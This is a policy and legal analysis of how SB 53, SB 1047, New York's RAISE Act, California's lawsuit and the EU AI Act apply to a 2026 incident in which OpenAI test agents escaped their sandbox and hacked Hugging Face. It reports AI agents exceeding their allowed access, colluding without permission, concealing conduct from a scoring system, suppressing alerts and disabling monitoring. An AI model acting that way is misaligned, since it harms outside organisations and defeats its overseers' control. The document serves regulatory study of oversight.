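Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with the public models on its platform. It had told law enforcement but did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI's alert came six days after the intrusion had peaked and concerned activity inside OpenAI's network.

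Once OpenAI knew of the breach, it acted faster than SB 53 would have required. If the breach had been a critical safety incident and the 15-day reporting period had started on 19 July, a report would have been due by 3 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. The earlier signs are more troubling because, according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July did not understand the wider significance of what its team had seen in May. A duty to report a model's escape from containment within 15 days would have produced a report around mid-June, roughly a month before the breach. It might also have forced someone at OpenAI to decide whether the May episode was serious.

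Outsiders could learn only what OpenAI chose to show them. Three days after the disclosure, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that Helen Toner, who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, said the company should share "far more details". OpenAI later gave METR and Redwood Research access to staff and to about 1,300 agent transcripts. The two organisations found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another without permission and that 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

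That is far more than SB 53 could have required. But OpenAI set the terms of the review, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the investigators had agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards, investigation or repairs had worked. The review also stopped at 13 July, so it did not cover the six days before OpenAI noticed. A regulator would most want to examine the parts that were left out.

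### Why the state said no report was due

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, who runs Cal OES's homeland security division, told a hearing of two California State Assembly committees that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of the hearing, records no explanation from him of how each category applied, but the text of the act provides most of that explanation.

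The weights category requires a death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported that the breach hurt anyone, so on the reported facts the category does not apply, regardless of what the agents accessed inside OpenAI.

The catastrophe category comes closer to covering the incident. The agents carried out a cyberattack that no human directed and evaded their developer's control, so their conduct matches two of the three kinds in the definition. But the act also defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the disaster, and there were no deaths and no sign of damage near $1 billion. Because the risk in the definition is the risk of the disaster itself, it would be strained to argue that the risk materialises when the dangerous conduct begins, even if luck or a quick response keeps the harm small.

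"Loss of control" describes the incident most naturally. The act does not define the phrase, but agents that attack another company during a test are outside their developer's control in any ordinary sense. Here too, the incident does not qualify because no one was injured, though a single injury would have been enough. At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said loss of control required 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, confusing this category with the one for catastrophes. But she was right that the law left "gaping holes", because a serious cyberattack usually harms data and finances without injuring anyone.

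The state's conclusion is open to argument on the deception category, the only one that requires no actual harm. The act's exclusion for evaluations applies only to deception, and only when the evaluation was designed to elicit deception against the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, yet KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* stated that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

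Two other conditions matter more. First, the model must have deceived its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring. METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had concealed some of their conduct, chiefly from the automated system that scored the test. A court could rule either way on whether this qualifies, because OpenAI ran that system, but it marked answers rather than supervising the agents. Second, the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's statements support this, since it called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. The arguments against are that the agents were trying to pass a test and that Hugging Face contained them.

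Snow spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood Research published their findings. A month after the hearing, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not intended to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company" reportable. That is a fair account of the injury-based categories, but it does not address deception. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing, summarised the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury and damage above $1 billion, and left out deception.

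A report would have had limited effects anyway. Cal OES must review incident reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but the act gives it no power to stop a test. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first yearly summary, with the companies' names removed, is not due until January 2027.

### Anthropic, Meta and an undisclosed case

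After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests and announced on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that a test environment run by an outside partner had been left connected to the internet by mistake. The models mistook the real organisations, whose names resembled those in the test, for part of the exercise. Anthropic halted the testing and notified the organisations. Meta disclosed a similar incident around the same time.

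Snow told the committees that the state knew of all these cases through voluntary disclosure, not a reporting obligation. They fall outside SB 53 for the same reason as OpenAI's. Anthropic's cases also show a problem that a wider definition would not solve. The 15-day reporting period starts at discovery, and Anthropic discovered its incidents only because another company's announcement prompted it to look. A reporting duty is therefore much less useful unless companies must also search for incidents.

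Guru added that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model, so SB 53 would not have required a report on it even if someone had been hurt. She suggested that lawmakers consider lowering the threshold.

Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the companies' openness had probably given the state more information than SB 53 would have. That was true of the cases she knew about. But Hugging Face had already announced its breach when OpenAI came forward, and voluntary disclosure looks less dependable when no victim has spoken first. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents had hijacked a German website.

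### What a better definition would cover

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It proposed that the law cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and that developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. The proposal would define such incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) described OpenAI as the first major AI company to seek changes to the act.

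The most useful word in the proposal is "could", which would require companies to report near misses. The reference to training matters less, because SB 53 already covers incidents during internal use, and the form that developers fill in asks whether an incident involved internal use. The harm requirement kept the July breach off the form. Extending the law to training would still close a smaller gap, because a model early in its training may not yet have used 10^26 operations.

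OpenAI's definition also fits the last accident rather closely. It would cover July's breach, but perhaps not an agent that took over another company's computers without touching confidential data, or one that shut down a service. An agent that escaped its test environment but stayed inside its developer's network might not count either, although a warning would be most valuable at that point.

Wiener thinks the vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have done better. It would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause mass casualties or cripple infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year, and keep the ability to shut a model down. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report events such as a model acting on its own when no user had asked it to, the escape of model weights, or a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. These events were reportable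 if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no one was injured.

In July, KQED reported that Wiener still considered SB 53 strong. In September, he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He is probably right about the reporting duty, since agents attacking a company without being told to is close to the first event on SB 1047's list of reportable incidents. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

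It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the breach. A shutdown capability would not have helped much, because OpenAI could already stop its models but did not know that it needed to. Audits might have helped if they had covered internal tests, since an auditor who asked in June how the company followed up signs of escape could have found the report from May. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group that supported the bill, claims only that the state could have started work on mandatory audits earlier.

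Similar pressures shaped the definition of an incident in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version legislators passed in June 2025 used SB 1047's list of events and required a report within 72 hours if an event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then secured amendments that replaced much of the bill with provisions modelled on SB 53. The amended act kept the 72-hour deadline but closely follows California's definition of an incident. Snow told the Assembly that the New York law was very similar to California's.

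| Definition | What makes an event reportable | July breach |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | A listed event that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Probably covered |
| RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 | Critical harm, or a listed event that is demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of it | Probably covered |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Injury, catastrophe, or deception that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Not covered, according to the state |
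| RAISE Act as finally amended | Close to SB 53 | Probably not covered |
| OpenAI's proposal, August 2026 | Conduct that could breach a third party's security and its confidential information | Covered |

New York's shorter deadline of three days instead of 15 would therefore have made no difference to an event like July's, because the deadline applies only once an event qualifies for reporting.

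A definition could describe the state of the system instead of listing harms or past accidents. For example, a developer might have to report whenever a model acted on a computer system that the developer had not authorised it to use, whatever the cause and whether or not anything broke. The NRC similarly told nuclear plants to prepare for a loss of power without specifying the cause. An inspector could check compliance against access logs, but a developer that kept poor logs would have fewer incidents to report, so the law would have to require the logs as well.

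### The case for a narrow law

One argument for the present law is that a state office with few specialists could miss an important report among hundreds of trivial ones, and Cal OES worries about being told of every security lapse at an AI company. However, the number of serious cases so far looks manageable. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta, who sued the company under general law in November, has described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. Even if all 80 had been reportable, officials could have read them. A law could also require quick reports for intrusions into other companies' systems and a quarterly list of lesser escapes.

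Newsom's veto message objected instead that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public "a false sense of security". Anthropic's incidents, which involved a non-frontier model, lend this some support. But SB 53 is at least as open to the criticism, because it uses the same 10^26 threshold and adds a revenue test for some duties, such as publishing a framework.

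Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret urging Newsom to veto SB 1047, and Khanna said that regulation belonged at the federal level. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* reported that the bill would give companies 15 days to report covered incidents. The United States still had no comprehensive AI statute in September, so in practice the only alternative to state rules was no rules.

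The best argument for SB 53's narrow scope is that the law was meant as a first step. *Trust but Verify* presents it that way, and lists better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to arrange. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Illinois and New York have passed laws based on SB 53, and might not have done so if it had been more contentious.

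SB 53 tells California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This leaves out the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Legislators can amend those two definitions at any time, but the act does not require anyone to review them, even after an incident that the definitions failed to cover.

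## California's lawsuit against OpenAI under general law

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026, three months after state officials concluded that SB 53 did not require the company to report it. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case under laws that apply to every business in the state and have no threshold for computing power, revenue or deaths. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* called it the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks.

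### The two claims

Bonta's first claim uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let agents access other organisations' systems without permission. His second claim is public nuisance, which in California means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the danger unsafe testing poses to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value.

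Beyond the Hugging Face hack, Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026 and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that he also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

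Bonta's figure of 80 known incidents comes from OpenAI. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which was more than it had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. International Business Times UK cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been much less serious than the July breach, and Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them.

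News accounts of the complaint describe no separate claim under SB 53. Bonta could still use the act indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes, but none of the accounts mentions such an argument. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but to rely on that ban Bonta would have to show that the statements concerned a risk on the scale the act defines, which the Unfair Competition Law does not require.

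### What the state is asking for

The state wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, which is a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, its for-profit arm. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both of them, the penalties would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The claim about misleading statements could cost more, because a court may count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, for example, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits it made through the alleged misconduct.

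The request for an injunction could matter more than the money. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the order would require OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. SB 53 does not let the state impose such requirements.

### What a general duty covers

A general duty lets a company decide how to meet it. When Bonta was pressing OpenAI in 2025 to make ChatGPT safer for children, he told The San Francisco Standard, "We leave it to them for the how" (*California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025). A general duty can also apply to hazards that lawmakers never considered, because nobody has to list them in advance. But courts usually hold a company responsible only for dangers that it knew about or should have expected.

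American workplace safety law is an example of this limit. The Occupational Safety and Health Act's general duty clause covers only "recognized hazards". To enforce it, the government must prove that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and that a feasible remedy was available.

The federal appeals court in Washington applied this test in *SeaWorld of Florida v. Perez* (2014). In 2010 a killer whale named Tilikum pulled trainer Dawn Brancheau into the water and killed her. No federal safety standard covered work with killer whales, so the Occupational Safety and Health Administration used the general duty clause. SeaWorld argued that its training and precautions made the work safe. The court treated the precautions as evidence against the company, because SeaWorld had special rules for Tilikum and its own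 incident reports recorded earlier dangerous behaviour by its whales. It upheld the finding that trainers should have worked behind barriers or at a safe distance.

The clause protects only an employer's own workers, so it could not have helped Hugging Face. The table applies the clause's test to the July breach as if the clause also protected outsiders.

| Element | SeaWorld | July breach |
|---|---|---|
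| A hazard existed | Trainers worked within reach of a killer whale | Agents under test for hacking could escape their environment |
| The company or industry recognised it | Incident reports and special rules for Tilikum | Years of public warnings about AI hacking; an agent seen on the internet in May |
| Death or serious injury was likely | Tilikum had already been involved in deaths | Hard to show, because the known damage was to computer systems |
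| A feasible remedy existed | Barriers or a minimum distance | Better isolation and monitoring, which OpenAI later adopted |

The July breach probably would not meet the third element. California's general laws do not include that requirement, so they are more useful than the workplace clause or most of SB 53's incident definition.

Knowledge also matters in nuisance cases. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, because they had known at the time that it was dangerous. A developer that caused harm nobody could have expected would have a strong defence. The defence would be much weaker for the next developer, because the first accident would have made the hazard known.

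### Was the attack foreseeable?

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. CBS News reported further allegations that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping and had itself warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

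The breach can be both "unprecedented", as OpenAI had described it, and foreseeable, because foreseeability depends on how specifically one describes the event. Hardly anyone would have predicted that hundreds of agents would cooperate to attack Hugging Face to do well on a test. But courts generally ask whether a company could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. A company that reduces a model's safeguards and sets it to hack can foresee that it may attack something outside the test. The state's argument is stronger because staff noticed an agent on the internet in late May.

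OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that all the major laboratories had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. His claim of unfair treatment has some force, because Anthropic and Meta have disclosed unauthorised intrusions by their own models. But pointing to the other laboratories could backfire as a legal defence, because a hazard that every major laboratory has identified is a recognised hazard. Showing that its precautions were as good as anyone's would help OpenAI more, though a court could still find that the whole industry had been careless.

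The state is also using OpenAI's publications against it, which could discourage companies from looking for hazards and writing about them. The workplace test makes ignorance less useful to an employer by counting what the industry knows as well as what the employer knows. That works less well at the frontier, where only one company may be in a position to notice a new hazard.

The claim about misleading statements does not depend on whether anyone could have foreseen what the agents would do. According to the attorney general's office, OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight. If that was untrue, the statement was misleading. So a company can be liable in connection with a hazard that nobody anticipated if it misdescribed its safeguards. It can reduce this risk by promising less, and several companies have already made their safety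 frameworks vaguer.

### Subpoenas and discovery as inspection

State attorneys general can demand a company's records without a law on AI. In June 2026, a month before the breach, a coalition of 42 attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena, as Lyn (2026) reported in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*. The reported subjects included advertising, health data, minors, deep learning models and sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter its users. They did not include whether agents could escape from a test. A subpoena is a poor way to find new hazards because investigators ask about the ones they have heard of.

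After the breach, state officials knew what to ask for. In a letter of 4 August, state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the intrusion, including any other accounts or services that its agents had used. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena that defined the intrusion partly by reference to OpenAI's blog post about it. According to the California Department of Justice, Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month that also covered other cybersecurity incidents.

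The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), citing the news site CyberScoop, quotes Bonta's complaint, which describes OpenAI's answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If Bonta is right, the company gave far more to METR and Redwood Research, which it had invited, than to California's attorney general.

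The lawsuit gives the attorney general stronger tools. In discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, he can demand internal messages and test logs and question staff under oath, and a judge can penalise a refusal. His lawyers can then examine whether OpenAI followed its framework and whether its safeguards were good enough. SB 53 does not provide for a review of the safeguards' adequacy.

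But the state filed its complaint four months after the attack, whereas an NRC inspector can find a worn-out hose before anyone needs it. No court has ruled on any of the allegations. Discovery cannot recover records that OpenAI never made, and NPR noted that the company had admitted to not monitoring its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. A judge may keep sensitive documents confidential, and a settlement could end the case before the public learns much from them.

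### The 2025 restructuring agreement

Bonta also has influence over OpenAI because the company began as a nonprofit. The attorneys general of California, where it has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, have special powers over nonprofits, according to WTOP News' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). OpenAI therefore sought their approval to restructure its for-profit arm in 2025.

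Bonta cleared the change after OpenAI signed a binding agreement with safety and security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a POLITICO report. One commitment was to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model. The state can therefore enforce a commitment that might otherwise have been voluntary. But OpenAI still reviews itself, and the reported terms do not give Bonta an inspector inside the company. He also could not readily extend the arrangement to developers such as Meta, which have always been ordinary businesses and need no such approval.

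### A judge as the author of safety requirements

If California wins its injunction, a judge will have to decide what a secure test environment is. An order to "test safely" would leave OpenAI unsure what to do and give the state little to enforce. A useful order would need terms that an outsider could check, such as no route from a hacking test to the internet, continuous monitoring of every run, and a deadline for stopping a run after a serious alert. If OpenAI disobeyed, the court could penalize it for contempt. The judge could also appoint an independent expert to check compliance.

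Such an order would reflect the evidence in the case, which concerns agents that escaped from tests, so it might not address a model that gave dangerous advice in biology or a danger that first appeared next year. To cover those, the judge would have to order OpenAI to search for new hazards and reassess its safeguards when it found one, which would be harder to justify with evidence of only one kind of accident.

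Florida has asked for something broader. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users, and described the company's practices in his complaint as a public nuisance. He later cited the hacks in a request for a temporary injunction, according to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). The injunction would bar OpenAI from developing new models without "third-party approved safety guardrails". Like British offshore law, it would require an outsider's acceptance in advance, but someone would first have to choose the third party and decide what it should approve.

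Two lawsuits by nonprofits also rely on general law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law and California's computer-access law, arguing that a developer cannot escape responsibility by saying "an AI did it". The computer-access law punishes people who *knowingly* enter a system without permission, so the court may have to decide whether an AI agent's knowledge counts as the company's. On 12 November a coalition of advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Claims Journal reported that the coalition also relies on laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings about the danger. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they have lost money or property, and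 a freeze on an entire industry is a very broad remedy for one judge to order.

Bonta's case is narrower and better supported by evidence, but an order in it would bind only OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta could go on testing as before unless someone sued them too. NPR reported that major AI companies had signed a White House-organised agreement on responsible development, but it is not binding.

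## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to test the models itself. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the Act's safety duties. Unlike SB 53, the code tells developers to look for risks beyond the ones it names.

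### Which models the Act covers

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act gives the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" four duties. The provider must test the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from developing the model. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. It must also secure the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

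Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, can spread widely and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from the models' reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. SB 53 covers only foreseeable risks, but the word "actual" extends the EU definition to harms that nobody could have foreseen, once they have happened.

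The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, so an unusually capable model below the threshold can still be covered. The threshold may soon cover too many models. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that deals with these models, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed the duties would apply to 5 to 15 companies. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years, and asked the Commission to consider a higher threshold or tests of ability.

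Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must still comply with the EU AI Act. The Act requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor an official European standard to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. A signatory that breaks the code has therefore not automatically broken the law, but it has lost its easiest proof of compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

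### Looking for risks beyond the four

Every signatory must assess four risks for each model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others by listing the risks the model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The company must take into account past incidents, near misses and relevant information from the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. It then considers the nature and possible sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic.

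The code's open-ended and fairly imaginative list of possible sources of risk includes a model's "lawlessness", its access to tools, and "colluding" with other AI models. A company that had taken the list seriously would have had reason to check for the kind of unauthorised cooperation that OpenAI's agents showed a year later.

A risk drops out of the process unless it is specific to the most advanced models, affects the EU market significantly and can spread at scale. Analysts can judge this reasonably well for a hazard they understand, but it is much harder for one that has only just appeared. The company makes the first judgement.

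Signatories must also carry out open-ended testing, which SaferAI found missing from most company frameworks. This is an advance, but the code requires the testing for each risk a company has already identified, to improve its understanding of that risk. Testers exploring a model's hacking ability might well discover that it cooperates with copies of itself, but they would need luck to find a danger in a field nobody had thought to test.

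For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers based on the model's abilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. For a risk outside the four, it may use other criteria if tiers don't suit. It must then add a safety margin that allows for improvements after testing, weak elicitation and safeguards that fail. The code doesn't say how large the margin must be, but the company's report on the model must detail it and state the foreseeable conditions under which the safety argument would no longer hold, much like the warning signs in a good safety case.

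The table sets out what each provision leaves behind for an inspector.

| Provision | Operative words | Evidence | Can an inspector judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for further risks | "compiling a list of risks that could stem from the model" | Description of the search and its results | Can see where the company looked, but not easily what it missed |
| Open-ended testing | "identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties" | Results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request | Yes, by reading the samples |
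| Safety margin | "appropriate for the systemic risk" | Written justification | Only by arguing about what is appropriate |
| Outside testing before release | "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" | Any available evaluators' reports, or the reason there were no evaluators | Yes |
| Monitoring after release | "appropriate post-market monitoring" | Updated report at least every six months for the most capable models, with some exceptions | Partly, because the listed methods are only examples |
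| Serious cybersecurity breach | "not later than five days" | Dated reports, and records kept for five years | Yes, if the company keeps good logs |

The provisions on outside evaluators are stronger than anything the companies had promised on their own. A signatory may go without evaluators if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, it must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would increase the risk.

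The AI Office receives the company's framework without redactions, and normally receives the report on a new model by the time of release. At least once a year, and sooner if a near miss suggests that its risks are no longer acceptable, the company must review whether the framework is adequate and whether the company is complying with it. The company must also explain each change to the framework in a log, which would have addressed SaferAI's complaint about unjustified changes.

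### What the Commission can demand

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission four powers over these models. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that the law requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance, a power that has no equivalent in SB 53.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The second ground matters more for unforeseen hazards because the office does not have to suspect a breach of the rules. An alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code.

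Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can also ask for safeguards against a systemic risk, but only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Another clause lets it ask providers to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, but omits Article 55. Read literally, the article requires the Commission to evaluate a model before requesting better safeguards, but not before requesting its withdrawal. The Commission would probably have trouble defending its decision if it requested a withdrawal without an investigation.

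Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million, far above SB 53's maximum for a violation. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules, withholding access, giving misleading answers, or ignoring a measure it has requested, but only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. A developer that searched properly and still missed a hazard would therefore have a good defence against a fine. The Commission could still ask it to add safeguards, because Article 93 does not depend on fault.

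The office also needs information about where to look for violations. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people who work with model providers, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. But the general complaints tool does not cover the duties in Articles 53 to 55. If an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the company therefore has no formal way to complain about the agent's developer unless it also builds on that developer's models.

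### The powers since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the gap as a grace period in which companies could work with the AI Office. Enforcement began on schedule on 2 August 2026.

By then the EU had amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the package postponed the separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 labels the passages that the Omnibus changed,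 and none of the four articles on the Commission's powers has such a label.

The AI Office first used those powers on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, and a separate group about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed in Dublin that the office had "started enforcing these rules". She did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

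Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, added that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient. The requests partly concerned whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The topics match those of 29 August, so these are probably the same requests. If the answers are also insufficient, the law then allows the Commission to evaluate the models itself. None of the accounts from October mentions an evaluation, a withdrawal or a fine.

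The European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

### The July breach under the code

OpenAI had signed the code before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the breach can serve as a test of the reporting rules. The deadlines run from the day a company becomes aware, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July.

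| Reportable event | Deadline | July breach | Initial report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | No sign of it | None |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks | 5 days | Yes | 25 July |
| Death | 10 days | No | None |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Possibly, if the agents reached personal data | 4 August |

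The incident fits the category that SB 53 lacks, a serious cyberattack that injures nobody. OpenAI would have met the deadline because it made its role public on 21 July. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the public knew.

Formal reporting would have required OpenAI to send updates at least every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must explain the root cause, including "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations", which METR and Redwood Research's review left out.

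The code would have been less useful before the attack. When staff saw an agent on the internet in late May, it was at most a near miss, which the code defines as a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. A near miss can oblige a company to review its framework and update its report on the model, but not to file a separate report. It is less clear whether the code would have required a report on the security incident of 5 July, when agents caused an internal service to fail. If OpenAI had treated it as a serious cybersecurity breach, its report would have been due on 10 July, the day before the agents began to compromise Hugging Face. But the code does not define "serious", so OpenAI could reasonably have decided that the failure did not qualify.

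A company may also fail to notice an incident, as Anthropic did at first. The code helps a little by requiring signatories to search sources such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases for signs that their models were involved. But Anthropic found its incidents in the records of its own tests, which the code does not specifically require companies to search.

The cybersecurity category also has a weakness. Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Cyberattacks are not on that list, and under the code, the Act's definitions prevail over its own. A company could therefore argue that it had to report a cyberattack only if the attack also had one of those effects. The law firm Latham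 & Watkins noted in 2025 that the code left the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear.

### Does the Act apply to a model under test?

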